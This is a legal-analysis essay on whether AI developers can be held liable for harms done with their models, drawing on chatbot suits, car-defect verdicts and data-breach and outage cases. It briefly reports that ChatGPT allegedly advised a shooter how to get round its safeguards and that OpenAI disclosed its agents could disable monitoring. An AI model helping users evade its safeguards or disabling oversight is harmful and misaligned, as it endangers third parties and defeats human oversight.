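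The plaintiffs could also argue for a duty without relying on Stacey's argument. In *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021), the Supreme Court of California explained that a plaintiff needs a special relationship when the defendant merely failed to protect someone from a danger it had not created. If ChatGPT helped the shooter prepare, OpenAI did more than fail to protect the victims. Mother Jones has reported that the chatbot advised her on how to get round its safeguards, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The plaintiffs could also ask why a banned user was able to open another account. Preventing that would not have required OpenAI to report anyone to the police.

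OpenAI accuses the plaintiffs of quoting the conversations selectively. It says ChatGPT refused the shooter's requests more than 1,800 times and suggested professional help more than 500 times, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026). These numbers are good evidence that the safeguards often worked, but they are also awkward for the company, since a jury may wonder why nobody looked at the account again after so many refusals. OpenAI could reply that an automatic refusal does not mean any employee knew about the request, but the plaintiffs would say that an employee should have known.

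Altman has apologised to the town for not alerting the police. The plaintiffs can use the apology as the defendant's own statement, though it does not establish that the law required a report. OpenAI has similarly argued, over the Florida State University shooting, that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

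In the latest ruling, on 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to keep the shooter's conversations sealed, apart from narrow exceptions such as advice on making weapons. OpenAI's request to dismiss the suits was still pending.

### Garcia and the question of what counts as a product

OpenAI also argues that the First Amendment covers conversations with a chatbot as it covers books and video games. A federal court in Florida had already considered this argument and whether a chatbot is a product.

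Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after forming an attachment to a character on Character.AI, an app for talking to invented personalities. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with the company's founders and Google. Her claims included negligence, defective design, failure to warn, wrongful death and deceptive trade practices.

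Garcia alleged that the founders of Character Technologies had worked on the technology at Google, where researchers had raised concerns about people reading too much into a chatbot's words, and had left to release it themselves. Warnings given at Google could help to show what the founders knew at Character Technologies, since they would still have known what they learned in their previous jobs. The same reasoning could apply to other AI companies whose founders came from a competitor.

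In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed. She treated the app as a product for Garcia's claims about its design, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. She declined to hold, at that early stage, that the chatbot's output was protected speech. On negligence, she accepted that releasing the app could create a duty of care because it allegedly exposed users to a foreseeable risk.

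The ruling was important, but Conway decided only whether the claims could go ahead if Garcia's allegations were true, and other courts do not have to follow her. In January 2026 the parties agreed to settle, so no jury decided whether the app was defective and no appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning.

Her distinction would fit many claims about a cyberattack. A power company would complain about a weak filter or poor checks on who could open an account, which resemble a missing age check more than an opinion. OpenAI would also find it harder to make its free speech argument about working attack code, which does its damage when a machine runs it, whether or not anybody reads it.

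A defendant's knowledge can also weaken a free speech defence. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeal court allowed a suit against the publisher of a manual for contract killers after a reader followed its instructions. But the publisher had conceded, for the sake of argument, that it knew and intended that criminals would use the book. A developer that publishes a warning and builds filters indicates instead that it wants to prevent harm.

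### How claimants get internal safety records

Discovery is the stage before trial when each side can compel the other to hand over relevant documents, answer written questions and produce witnesses to testify under oath. It matters in these cases because the families start with chat histories and news reports, while the company holds the other evidence. The Raines have also sued ten unnamed employees who they say helped rush the launch, and plan to name them once they learn who they are.

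To prove what they allege, the families would want:

- test schedules and results, including any tests that the company shortened or cancelled
- messages recommending a delay, and the replies
- old versions of the model's instructions, with the reasons for each change
- automated flags on a user's account, reviewers' notes and the policy on telling the police

The lawyers who asked for the California cases to be grouped expect to review terabytes of data and question numerous witnesses. OpenAI can object that a request is irrelevant or costs too much for what it would reveal. It can ask the judge to keep trade secrets confidential, and it can withhold private communications seeking legal advice. But copying a lawyer into an ordinary safety memo does not make it privileged. If a company deliberately destroys records to keep them out of a lawsuit, the judge may tell jurors to presume that the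 records were unfavorable to the company.

Documents exchanged in discovery usually stay private until someone files them in court. The public then has a right to see many of them, which is why Corley had to rule on the Tumbler Ridge conversations. OpenAI had cited the Stored Communications Act, a federal law that restricts the disclosure of users' electronic messages, but Corley found that the company had not shown that the Act applied to ChatGPT. If other judges agree, a developer would find it harder to use the Act to withhold an attacker's conversations from victims of a cyberattack, who may have no other proof of which model the attacker used.

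### What carries over to an attack on infrastructure

The following table compares what a company might know in the two settings. The infrastructure examples are invented.

| What the company knows | Chatbot suits | Attack on a power grid | Precautions a claimant might demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model can cause this kind of harm | Raine: staff allegedly advised a delay | Tests show that the model can break into grid software | More testing, better filters, a later release |
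| One user is dangerous | Tumbler Ridge: reviewers allegedly saw a credible threat | Staff see one account repeatedly asking how to disable substations | Ban the user, block new accounts, perhaps tell the police |
| One user threatens a known target | The alleged stalker's former girlfriend sued | The account is scanning a named company's network | Warn the target |

A warning has to concern the kind of harm that occurred, as Judge Richard Seeborg recognised in April 2026 when he refused to pause a federal suit over a man who killed his mother and himself. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports his reasoning that failure to warn depends on the specific risks a company knew about, which may differ for self-harm and harm to others. Suicide and sabotage differ even more, so internal memos about vulnerable teenagers would do very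 little to support a power company suing over sabotage.

Much of the design evidence would not transfer to a hacking case either. The Raines and Garcia allege that chatbots encouraged emotional dependence, which has little to do with why a hacker would use a model.

Claims based on what a developer knew about a particular user could carry over well to hacking cases, where acting on that knowledge might even be easier. A violent user may never say whom he means to hurt, but an attacker who asks for help with a network often has to describe it. Telling a power company that somebody is scanning its systems takes little effort and does little harm if the suspicion is wrong. Anthropic already looks for attacks spread over many requests, so a claimant could ask what its staff had found and how quickly they acted. Michael Lines, who survived a suicide attempt, includes a claim for "negligent undertaking"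 in his complaint against OpenAI. Under this theory, someone who takes on a protective task must do it carefully. It could apply to monitoring for hackers, although a claimant usually has to show that the carelessness increased the danger or that somebody relied on the protection.

The largest difference is the type of injury. *Tarasoff* and the chatbot suits concern death or physical harm to particular people, the harms courts are most willing to compensate. The death of a patient whose ventilator stopped in a power cut would be a harm of this kind, but a bank or power company that lost only money would face the economic loss rule.

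Tumbler Ridge is the case most like an infrastructure attack, because most of the victims had no dealings with OpenAI and a criminal's decision came between the company's conduct and the harm. Corley has yet to decide whether to dismiss the suits. If she finds only that OpenAI had no duty to call the police, a power company could still claim that the model's safeguards were badly designed. A finding that a developer owes no duty to people its users attack would be a much more serious obstacle to such a claim.

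## How juries treat companies that wrote down the risk: the Ford Pinto, experiments and Tesla

Garcia settled before trial and the Raines have no trial date, so the best evidence of how jurors treat a company that recorded a danger comes from cases against carmakers. The best known involved the Ford Pinto, a small car of the 1970s whose fuel tank could burst when another car hit it from behind. The court record only partly supports the lesson many people drew from the case, that a company should never write down what safety costs.

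### Grimshaw v. Ford

In May 1972 Lilly Gray's six-month-old Pinto stalled on a freeway near San Bernardino, California. The car that hit it had braked to between 28 and 37 miles per hour, but the Pinto still caught fire. Gray died a few days later, and her 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw, survived with severe burns. The California Court of Appeal's *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co* (1981) presents the facts in the way most favourable to the Grimshaw side, as appeal courts do for the side that won the jury's verdict.

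Ford wanted a car that weighed no more than 2,000 pounds and cost no more than $2,000. It put the fuel tank behind the rear axle, with only nine or ten inches of space to absorb a crash and a row of bolts that could pierce the tank. In Ford's tests at 21 miles per hour, the tank leaked more than a proposed federal standard would have allowed. Cars Ford modified passed similar tests. A rubber or nylon lining for the tank would have cost $8 or less. Spending $15.30 a car would have made the tank safe in a collision like Gray's.

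Harley Copp, who had run the crash tests, testified that Ford's top managers knew all this and went ahead to save money. His successor admitted that the results had gone up the chain of command. The jury also had a report, which executives discussed in April 1971, on how much Ford would save by delaying even minimal repairs.

The jury awarded Grimshaw $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages. The trial judge cut the punitive award to $3.5 million. The appeal court upheld the lower figure, reasoning that Ford had weighed people's lives against its profits.

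Besides showing that Ford knew of a danger, its documents linked a failed test and a cheap repair to the executives who decided against the repair. An AI developer would be in a similar position if its managers read that a filter had failed, knew that a better one was ready and released the model without it.

### What the famous memo was

Mother Jones' *Pinto Madness* (1977) told a simpler story, in which Ford delayed the repairs for eight years because of an internal calculation that put a price on human life. The calculation went roughly like this:

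- cost of the repair: $11 × 12.5 million vehicles = $137.5 million
- benefit: 180 deaths avoided at $200,000 each, plus injuries and burnt vehicles = about $50 million

In 1991 Gary Schwartz, a law professor, published a correction, *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case*. *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* (Viscusi, 2015) draws on it to explain that the memo was about fires after rollovers, not rear-end collisions. Ford wrote the memo in response to a proposed rule from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator. The 12.5 million vehicles in the memo were a year's sales for the whole industry, not a count of Pintos.

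Schwartz also reported that the trial judge had refused to let Grimshaw's lawyers use the memo to support punitive damages. But Viscusi, an economist at Vanderbilt University, writes that lawyers used it in court to portray Ford as callous. If Schwartz is right, the memo cannot explain the $125 million award. However, the April 1971 report also dealt with the cost of safety, so the jury could have concluded without the memo that Ford had put money ahead of safety.

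Later juries did see calculations of this kind, and some of them responded with enormous awards.

| Case | What the company had calculated | Jury's punitive award | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moseley v. General Motors, Georgia, 1993 | Preventing fuel fires was worth about $2.20 per new car | $101 million | An appeal court ordered a new trial |
| Jimenez v. Chrysler, South Carolina, 1997 | A stronger door latch, at 50 cents a vehicle plus tooling, cost more than it was worth | $250 million | An appeal court threw out the award |
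| Anderson v. General Motors, California, 1999 | The same $2.20 memo | $4.8 billion | The trial judge cut it to about $1.1 billion |

Jurors interviewed after the Moseley trial kept repeating that "they knew". But General Motors (GM) had also miscalculated by valuing a life at $200,000, as Ford had. Viscusi calculates that at the $7 million per life economists were using around 1999, moving the fuel tank would have been worth $77 a car, against a cost of $8.59. The memo therefore showed both a known danger and a bad decision, and we cannot tell from the verdict which of them the jurors were punishing.

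### Viscusi's experiment

An experiment can separate the two by asking people to judge a company whose calculation was sound. In *Corporate risk analysis* (2000), Viscusi asked 489 people eligible for jury service to judge versions of an invented car case. The company had decided not to spend $40 million, or $400 a vehicle, on redesigning the car's electrical system, which would have prevented ten expected deaths. A court had already awarded $800,000 in compensation, and the participants had to decide whether to add punitive damages and how much.

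The versions differed in whether the company had analysed the risk and in the value it had put on a life. Two years later, Viscusi tested two more versions on another 206 people.

| What the company did | Share favouring punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| Made no analysis and thought any risk was not significant | 85% | $1 million |
| Made an analysis valuing a life at $800,000 | About the same | $3.5 million |
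| Made an analysis valuing a life at $3 million, as NHTSA then did | No lower | $10 million |
| Ignored an analysis by one of its engineers (2002) | 89% | $3 million |
| Made an analysis and explained how similar ones had led to safer cars (2002) | 76% | $1 million |

The $10 million award is the most troubling result. Ten lives at $3 million each, the government's figure for the value of a life, come to $30 million. That is less than the $40 million cost of the redesign, so the company passed the Hand formula's test for negligence. People still wanted to fine it ten times as much as a company that had made no analysis. Viscusi suggests that they treated the $3 million as a figure the award should exceed, since they wanted to make the company care more about safety than it already did.

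A good explanation brought the median award back to $1 million, and fewer people wanted to punish the company at all. This is somewhat encouraging for a developer, especially one that can show that earlier tests led it to hold back a model or add a safeguard. But the result for the ignored engineer suggests that a company cannot expect much credit for employing a safety researcher whose advice it didn't take.

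However, Viscusi's experiment does not quite test candour. The company that made no analysis also believed that the risk was not significant, so he was not comparing companies that had the same knowledge and differed only in candour. None of his hypothetical companies warned the public, either. Participants may have been offended by the monetary value placed on a life, which a system card describing a model's hacking skill does not include.

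Unlike real jurors, Viscusi's participants read only a few paragraphs and answered alone. They never heard an engineer explain the design or a defence lawyer question the victim's expert. Discussion might not have made them more lenient. *Can Tort Juries Punish Competently?*, Feigenson's review of a book of about twenty such experiments, reports that awards became larger and more erratic when people deliberated as juries. But judges also review real awards, and Viscusi's *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts* reports that state judges made fewer mistakes about risk than the mock jurors did.

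Other scholars objected to using this research to argue for changes in the law. Neil Vidmar, of Duke Law School, criticised the claims in the book that Feigenson reviewed. Lempert's *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards* attacked a related study by Viscusi and Reid Hastie on hindsight bias, the tendency to think an event was more likely once it has happened. MacCoun accepted Viscusi's result in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, but thought it unsurprising after the uproar over the Pinto.

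Hindsight would be a problem for AI developers even if they never calculated anything. In a 1990 case about an escalator, Judge Frank Easterbrook wrote that the injured passenger appears in court "as a person, not a probability", while the people whom the design protected are invisible. After an attack on a power grid, jurors would meet people who had lost their heating, but not the customers of another power company that had used the same model to find and repair flaws in its own systems.

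### Tesla and the danger of praise

A company can also face liability for overstating how good its product is. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, a system that helps with steering and braking but needs an attentive driver. He dropped his phone, bent to look for it and went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour. His car hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo.

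The plaintiffs argued that Tesla should have prevented drivers from using Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and checked more carefully that they were watching the road. They also said that Tesla had exaggerated what the system could do. According to Hanson Bridgett (2025), a law firm, the plaintiffs tried to show the jury public statements by Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) explains that even the name Autopilot counted against the company, because critics had long called it misleading.

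In August 2025 the jury put 33 per cent of the blame on Tesla and 67 per cent on McGee. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports awards of $19.5 million to Benavides's estate, $23.1 million to Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement. It later argued that references to Musk's statements had misled the jury, but Judge Beth Bloom rejected the argument and upheld the verdict in February 2026, as Electrek (2026) reports.

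Tesla had repeatedly warned drivers to pay attention, which probably helped persuade jurors that McGee was mostly at fault. Its and Musk's praise of Autopilot helped the plaintiffs. An AI developer that responded to the Pinto cases by replacing its warnings with reassurance would therefore replace one kind of evidence against it with another, as OpenAI has found in California. But nobody can say how much of the $200 million was due to Musk's words. The jury also heard suggestions that Tesla had deleted data from the crash, which may have angered jurors more.

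The punitive award may be overturned on appeal. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market group supporting Tesla's appeal, argues that Florida law rules out such damages when a manufacturer followed industry standards, tried to reduce the risk, or was less to blame than somebody else. It relies on *Tesla v. Banner*, in which a Florida appeal court rejected punitive damages in a similar Autopilot case in 2025. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, also supports Tesla, although he is suing OpenAI for ignoring dangers it knew about. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* says he wants the court to throw out the judgment or at least limit punitive damages to three times compensation. That would be about $128 million if the court counts only Tesla's share of the compensation. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026)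 listed the appeal as pending in July.

The foundation's argument would help AI developers. After a cyberattack, a criminal would usually bear most of the blame, and a developer with working filters could show that it had tried to reduce the risk. The argument would also give developers a reason to keep careful records, since a company would struggle to prove years of testing and improvement without them.

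### Whether developers will say less

VandeHei and Allen call candour "good for safety but terrible for litigation", and think it rational for company lawyers to discourage it. GM did so in a memo, telling staff to avoid "judgment words" in reports. These included "deathtrap" and "you're toast", but also "defect", "dangerous" and "safety". The memo became public after a faulty ignition switch had killed at least 13 people.

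GM officials classified the ignition switch as a matter of "convenience". By 2007 the company had estimated that a recall would cost $100 million, but it did not begin one until 2014. The Department of Transportation values a life at $9.1 million, so preventing even 13 deaths would have been worth $118 million, more than the recall's cost. Viscusi thinks GM stopped discussing safety openly because juries had punished it for the earlier memos, though he admits that nobody has proved the connection. The policy failed to protect GM legally, because the list of banned words became evidence of how the company treated safety.

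In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) predict instead that thorough documentation will reduce a responsible AI developer's exposure to lawsuits. They cite research in which judges, lawyers and insurers said that good records of a nuclear operator's risk management could significantly reduce its liability. They also point to aviation, where companies must document software throughout its life and outsiders check the records. In *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, Monroy, of the consultancy Verdict Insight Partners, gives similar advice to businesses that use AI agents. Monroy warns that jurors may treat even unexpected behaviour by an AI system as foreseeable.

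Both predictions could be right, because records of precautions help the defence while records of accepted risks help the plaintiff. But a company often doesn't know which kind it is creating. A researcher who reports a weak filter, for example, cannot know whether managers will approve a repair. A cautious lawyer might tell the researcher to report it by phone rather than in writing, and the company could then lose both its evidence of care and its best chance of fixing the filter.

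On the whole, developers appear to have kept disclosing risks in 2026. OpenAI disclosed in October that its agents could disable monitoring, even though Florida had already sued it and California was investigating it. Anthropic kept publishing system cards. But outsiders cannot see what lawyers removed from the drafts, and the law now requires some of these disclosures. The companies' lawyers are more likely to influence internal messages, which no law requires anyone to write and which have done defendants the most damage.

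### Rules that protect safety reports elsewhere

Legislators and courts have tried to reduce this problem in several fields by restricting what plaintiffs can use. Rule 407, which keeps later repairs out of evidence, already applies to AI developers in federal court, but a plaintiff can still mention a repair if the company disputes that it was feasible. Many federal courts also admit a company's investigation of an accident, because investigating a fault is not the same as repairing it. If a developer responded to an attack by adding a filter and publishing a report on why the old one failed, the jury might never hear about the filter but could well read the report. In California, a plaintiff could use the new filter too, because the state's Supreme Court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that California's version of the rule does not apply to strict product liability.

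Aviation has a stronger rule. After a crash, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates and publishes a report on the probable cause. Federal law prevents anyone from using any part of that report in a suit for damages, although they can use the investigators' factual findings. This lets the Board state its conclusions without deciding who pays. Congress could do the same for AI if it had an independent body investigate serious incidents. But that rule would protect only the body's conclusions. It wouldn't protect a developer's system card, just as the aviation rule doesn't protect an airline's internal memos.

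The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 comes closer to protecting companies that are candid about their own mistakes. A hospital can send an analysis of its mistakes to a registered patient safety organisation, which studies reports from many hospitals. Injured patients generally cannot obtain that analysis or use it in court, but they can still get their medical records. Frontier developers could use a similar system to tell one another about jailbreaks and escaped agents, and victims could still get the logs of the attack.

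The privilege would work best for near misses that companies now have little reason to report. In 2017 the Supreme Court of Florida held that hospitals could not use the Act to withhold incident reports that state law required, and by the same reasoning the privilege would not cover documents that SB 53 requires. Because the privilege depends on confidentiality, making it too broad might lead developers to move facts from their public system cards into private reports, and power companies and banks would then lose warnings they could have acted on.

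Viscusi proposes protecting companies' cost calculations. If a company followed the government's method and its value for a human life, and found that a safety measure cost more than it was worth, the company could show the analysis to the jury but the plaintiff could not. If the analysis favoured the measure and the company rejected it anyway, the plaintiff could use the analysis, as it can now. This would almost reverse the usual rule, under which a company's statements are much easier for its opponent to introduce than for the company.

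The proposal makes sense for cars, because engineers have decades of crash statistics. AI developers have no comparable record of attacks on power grids, so a court would find it hard to tell a sound estimate from a self-serving one. In the invented example, a $200 million delay would make a $20 billion attack 1.5 percentage points less likely. That reduction is worth $300 million, more than the delay costs, so the plaintiff can use the analysis. If the developer estimated 0.9 points instead, the delay would be worth only $180 million, and the developer alone would decide whether the jury saw the figures.

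## Whether a bank or a power company could recover its losses: lessons from breaches, outages and blackouts

Lilly Gray and Richard Grimshaw suffered severe burns, so Ford could hardly deny owing them a duty of care. A bank whose systems stop working has usually lost only money, and American courts have long been reluctant to make careless companies pay for purely financial losses. A judge could therefore rule against the bank before a jury saw the developer's memos, even if the bank could prove that the developer knew exactly what its model might do.

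### The economic loss rule

Under the economic loss rule, a plaintiff suing for negligence usually cannot recover financial losses that come without injury or property damage. Ramakrishnan cites *Robins Dry Dock v. Flint* (1927), in which a dry dock damaged a steamship's propeller. The company that had hired the ship could not use it during the repairs, so it sued the dock. It lost because the ship belonged to somebody else.

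The rule does not exclude financial loss that follows from damage to the claimant's own property. If an attacker burns out a factory's motor, the owner can claim the price of the motor and the profit lost while waiting for a new one. A café across the road that loses its lunch trade cannot claim, because its own property was not damaged.

Courts give two main reasons for the rule against recovering purely financial losses in negligence. Businesses can protect themselves through contracts and insurance, and a single mistake can cost so many people money that liability would have no sensible limit. Showing that the loss was foreseeable is not enough to avoid the rule. In 2019 the Supreme Court of California applied it to a gas leak near Los Angeles that had driven thousands of families from their homes. Local businesses predictably lost customers, but they could not recover the lost income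 in negligence. A bank would face the same difficulty if it based its claim on a developer's warning that attackers might target banks.

### Two rulings on stolen card data

Banks have tested the rule most often after thefts of card data, which force them to refund fraudulent payments and issue new cards. In late 2013 hackers stole the card details of about 110 million customers of Target, a large retailer. The banks alleged that Target had switched off a security feature that would have stopped the hackers and had ignored early signs of the attack. Target answered that Minnesota law generally imposes no duty to protect people from someone else's crime.

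The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, in *In re Target* (2014), let the banks' negligence claim against Target proceed. The judge reasoned that the banks were challenging Target's own conduct, which had allegedly created a foreseeable risk to them. He also weighed the moral blame attached to that conduct, the value of preventing future harm and the burden of imposing a duty. A Minnesota statute that makes some retailers reimburse banks after a breach supported his conclusion.

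A developer that released a model with a filter switched off would be in a similar position to Target. But the Target ruling is weak authority on the economic loss rule, because the judge never discussed the rule when he allowed the negligence claim. Target later settled with the banks for about $39 million, so no appeals court reviewed his reasoning.

The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, reached the opposite result in *Community Bank of Trenton v. Schnuck Markets, Inc.* (2018). Hackers had spent four months collecting card data from Schnucks, a Midwestern grocery chain, and put about 2.4 million cards at risk. The banks alleged that Schnucks knew of the breach for 16 days before announcing it, and that the hackers may have compromised more than 300,000 cards in that time. Even so, the court rejected their claims under Illinois and Missouri law.

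The court relied on the contracts that connect everyone in the card system. Schnucks had no contract with these banks, but both had joined a network whose rules set security standards and let banks recover some of their losses. The network had charged Schnucks more than $1.5 million. The banks put their damages in the tens of millions, but the court thought that the rules gave them a remedy, even if a disappointing one, and that they had accepted the risk of not recovering everything.

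Foreseeability hurt the banks' case. Illinois makes an exception to the economic loss rule for injury or property damage caused by a sudden or dangerous event. The Seventh Circuit found no such event, partly because data breaches were "a foreseeable (and foreseen) risk" of joining the card networks. A developer might similarly argue that every bank had read its warnings about hackers, but this would be less convincing because a bank does not agree to a risk by reading about it.

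A bank attacked with an AI model could also point out that it shares no network of contracts with the developer, but the traditional rule bars purely financial claims between strangers too, so the bank would need a court to make an exception. *Schnuck* offers some support for one, drawing on the law professor Catherine Sharkey. Under her approach, courts should ask whether existing contracts push a serious risk onto outsiders who had no part in making them.

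CU Times' *Data breach* (2018) reports that two other federal appeal courts had agreed with the Seventh Circuit, while the Fifth Circuit had allowed banks to sue a payment company under New Jersey law. New Jersey permits some claims for purely financial loss by an identifiable group that the defendant knew, or should have known, was likely to suffer it. A developer's warning could help plaintiffs considerably with such a claim, and a developer that has designed filters to protect interbank payment systems has more or less identified the group.

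### The 1977 New York blackout

The economic loss rule doesn't block claims by injured people, but they can lose for a different reason when a disaster affects a whole city. On 13 July 1977, the power company Con Edison left most of New York City without electricity for about 25 hours. Lightning had hit the system, and an employee had then failed to follow instructions to reduce the load. A jury found Con Edison grossly negligent, meaning its carelessness was much worse than an ordinary mistake, and awarded a grocery chain $40,500 for spoiled food and lost business.

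The city and 14 public bodies then also sued. In *Koch v. Consolidated Edison Co. of New York, Inc.* (1984), New York's highest court held that Con Edison could not dispute its gross negligence a second time, even though it faced more than $200 million in claims over the blackout. An AI developer would have the same reason to take a small first lawsuit seriously, because if one shop with a ruined freezer proved gross negligence, later claimants in some courts might not have to prove it again.

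The court was much stricter about which losses the city could recover. The city could claim for damaged property, including damage by looters if Con Edison should have foreseen the looting. It could not recover overtime for police and firefighters, or the taxes and transit fares it would otherwise have collected. A city that paid for emergency services during an AI-assisted blackout would probably face the same limits.

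Julius Strauss, who was 77, lived in a Queens apartment building where an electric pump supplied the water. On the second day of the blackout, he went to the basement to get water and fell on the dark stairs. He bought the electricity for his apartment from Con Edison, but his landlord paid for the lighting on the stairs. In *Strauss v. Belle Realty Co* (1985), the New York Court of Appeals held five to two that Con Edison owed him no duty on the stairs.

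The majority accepted that his injury might have been foreseeable and that Con Edison had been grossly negligent. It rejected his claim because visitors, delivery workers and shoppers across the city could bring similar ones, and it wanted to keep liability within "controllable limits". Judge Meyer dissented, arguing that this reasoning reduced a company's responsibility as the number of its victims grew. He would have required Con Edison to prove that liability would cripple it.

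Even customers could not always recover their losses. The owner of a looted supermarket in the South Bronx blamed the darkness in the surrounding streets, but Con Edison's duty to the store covered power to its premises and not the street lights, according to LexPlug's *Lilpan Food Corp. v. Consolidated Edison Co*.

*Strauss* could be a problem for anyone suing an AI developer over a blackout. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that judges sometimes limit liability for very large disasters because they consider it unfair or undesirable. In its defense, a developer could even cite Anthropic's warning that insurers together might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, as evidence of the crushing liability that Meyer wanted Con Edison to prove.

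Still, there is a good argument for treating a developer differently. *Strauss* followed a 1928 opinion by Judge Benjamin Cardozo about a water company that failed to supply enough pressure to put out a fire. Cardozo distinguished a defendant that withholds a benefit from one that has "launched a force or instrument of harm". Con Edison failed to deliver electricity, whereas a developer that releases a dangerous model has put something harmful into circulation.

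Cardozo also left open whether the result should differ if a defendant showed "reckless and wanton indifference to consequences measured and foreseen". The majority in *Strauss* thought Con Edison's conduct less culpable than that. A developer's tests and memos could be important evidence that it had measured the consequences, but the claimant would still have to prove indifference.

### Delta v. CrowdStrike

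When the victim is the defendant's customer, their contract may determine how much the victim can recover. On 19 July 2024 the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that disabled computers around the world. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights. According to 2LT, an Australian news site, Delta put its lost revenue and extra costs at $550 million and its fuel savings at $50 million.

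Delta sued in Georgia that October. CrowdStrike argued that state law barred the airline from recovering its losses through tort claims. In May 2025 Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe ruled that Delta could try to prove gross negligence, as Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025) reports. Gizmodo quotes her as saying that, on Delta's account, testing the update "on one computer" would have revealed the error. She also allowed a computer trespass claim based on Delta's allegation that CrowdStrike had entered its systems without permission.

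Reports differ on how much of Delta's lawsuit against CrowdStrike could proceed. Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* says that Judge Ellerbe dismissed the claims for fraud, product liability and deceptive practices. ch-aviation's *US court allows Delta to pursue lawsuit over cyber outage* says that all the claims could proceed except two that Delta had withdrawn.

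The outcome of Delta's case against CrowdStrike may depend on whether CrowdStrike was grossly negligent or just negligent. Georgia courts generally don't let a company use a contract to limit its liability for gross negligence, which there means failing to take even the care that a careless person would take. If Delta proves gross negligence, it has a chance of recovering most of its $500 million. Otherwise the contract's cap could leave it with about 1 per cent of that sum. CrowdStrike's lawyer expects the court either to find Delta's case weak or to cap the damages at a few million dollars.

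Many businesses use frontier models under contracts that limit damages. If criminals used the same model to attack one of these businesses, the developer might argue that the limit applied. The outcome would depend on whether the contract limited damages only for problems with the customer's own use of the service. If the developer had tested its safeguards for months, gross negligence would also be harder to prove than in a case against CrowdStrike, because a failure to run one obvious test is much easier to explain to a jury than a shortcoming in a test that was run.

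CrowdStrike's *Commitments and Contingencies*, a financial disclosure written after August 2025, still lists Delta's case, and coverage of the dispute mentions no verdict or settlement. CrowdStrike also reports that a federal court dismissed a suit passengers brought directly against it because federal airline law displaced their state-law claims, even though they had not sued an airline.

Insurance has probably helped some victims more than tort law has. United Airlines says that seven insurers paid their shares of its losses from the outage, and it is suing an eighth for $5 million (Insurance Business, *United Airlines says Homesite alone refused to pay its CrowdStrike claim*, 2026). An insurer that pays can often take over its customer's claim against whoever caused the loss, but it faces the same contract limits and economic loss rule.

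### An invented attack on a bank and a grid operator

The following hypothetical case applies these rulings to an AI model. A developer releases a model after reporting in its system card that the model can complete most steps of an attack on banking and grid software. Criminals open an account, get past the filters and use the model to break into a bank and a grid operator. At the bank, they steal money from customers' accounts, wipe records and shut down payments for four days. At the grid operator, they overload two transformers, which burn out and leave a city without power. Nobody catches the criminals, so the victims sue the developer.

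The grid operator has the stronger claim to a duty of care because the attack destroyed its transformers, which is property damage. The bank mostly lost money, and in many states a judge would dismiss its claim for that loss. The system card doesn't change this difference between them, because both victims can prove that the attack was foreseeable.

The developer would next argue that the criminals caused the harm. That defence is weak if the precaution the developer neglected was meant to protect against criminals. Under section 449 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a third party's crime does not excuse a defendant whose conduct was careless because that crime was likely. A misuse filter is meant to stop people like these, so a developer that carelessly released a bad one would have trouble arguing that the criminals broke the chain of causation.

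A judge could still decide that the developer had no duty to control its users. In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), New York's highest court rejected a similar claim against gun manufacturers over the way they marketed and sold handguns. It explained that courts impose such duties when a defendant's relationship with the wrongdoer or the victim puts the defendant in the best position to prevent the harm. A gun manufacturer loses control of a gun after selling it, but a developer running a model on its own servers can watch how customers use it and close their accounts. *Hamilton* would better protect a developer that had let anyone download the model.

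The developer might also argue that the model chose the targets by itself, but a California law, AB 316, bars developers from using an AI system's autonomy as a standalone defence (Yao, 2026, *Acting with AI*).

### Proving that the model made the difference

Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that the victims may never learn that the criminals used AI. If they do, the developer's logs could show which model the criminals used and whether it gave them working attack code or only helped with their spelling. Yao proposes using such logs to trace, step by step, what the user asked for and what the system did, though he was writing mainly about AI agents that go wrong.

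Even complete logs cannot show what would have happened without the model. Suppose experts agree that these criminals had a 70 per cent chance of breaking into the grid operator with the model and a 20 per cent chance without it. Of every 70 attacks that succeeded with its help, about 20 would have succeeded anyway.

- chance that the model made the difference: (70 − 20) ÷ 70 = about 71%
- the same chance if a rival's model would have raised 20% to 40%: (70 − 40) ÷ 70 = about 43%

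The operator has to show that its version is more likely than not to be true, so it succeeds on the first set of figures and fails on the second. A developer could therefore benefit from the release of other capable models, even if those models made the world more dangerous.

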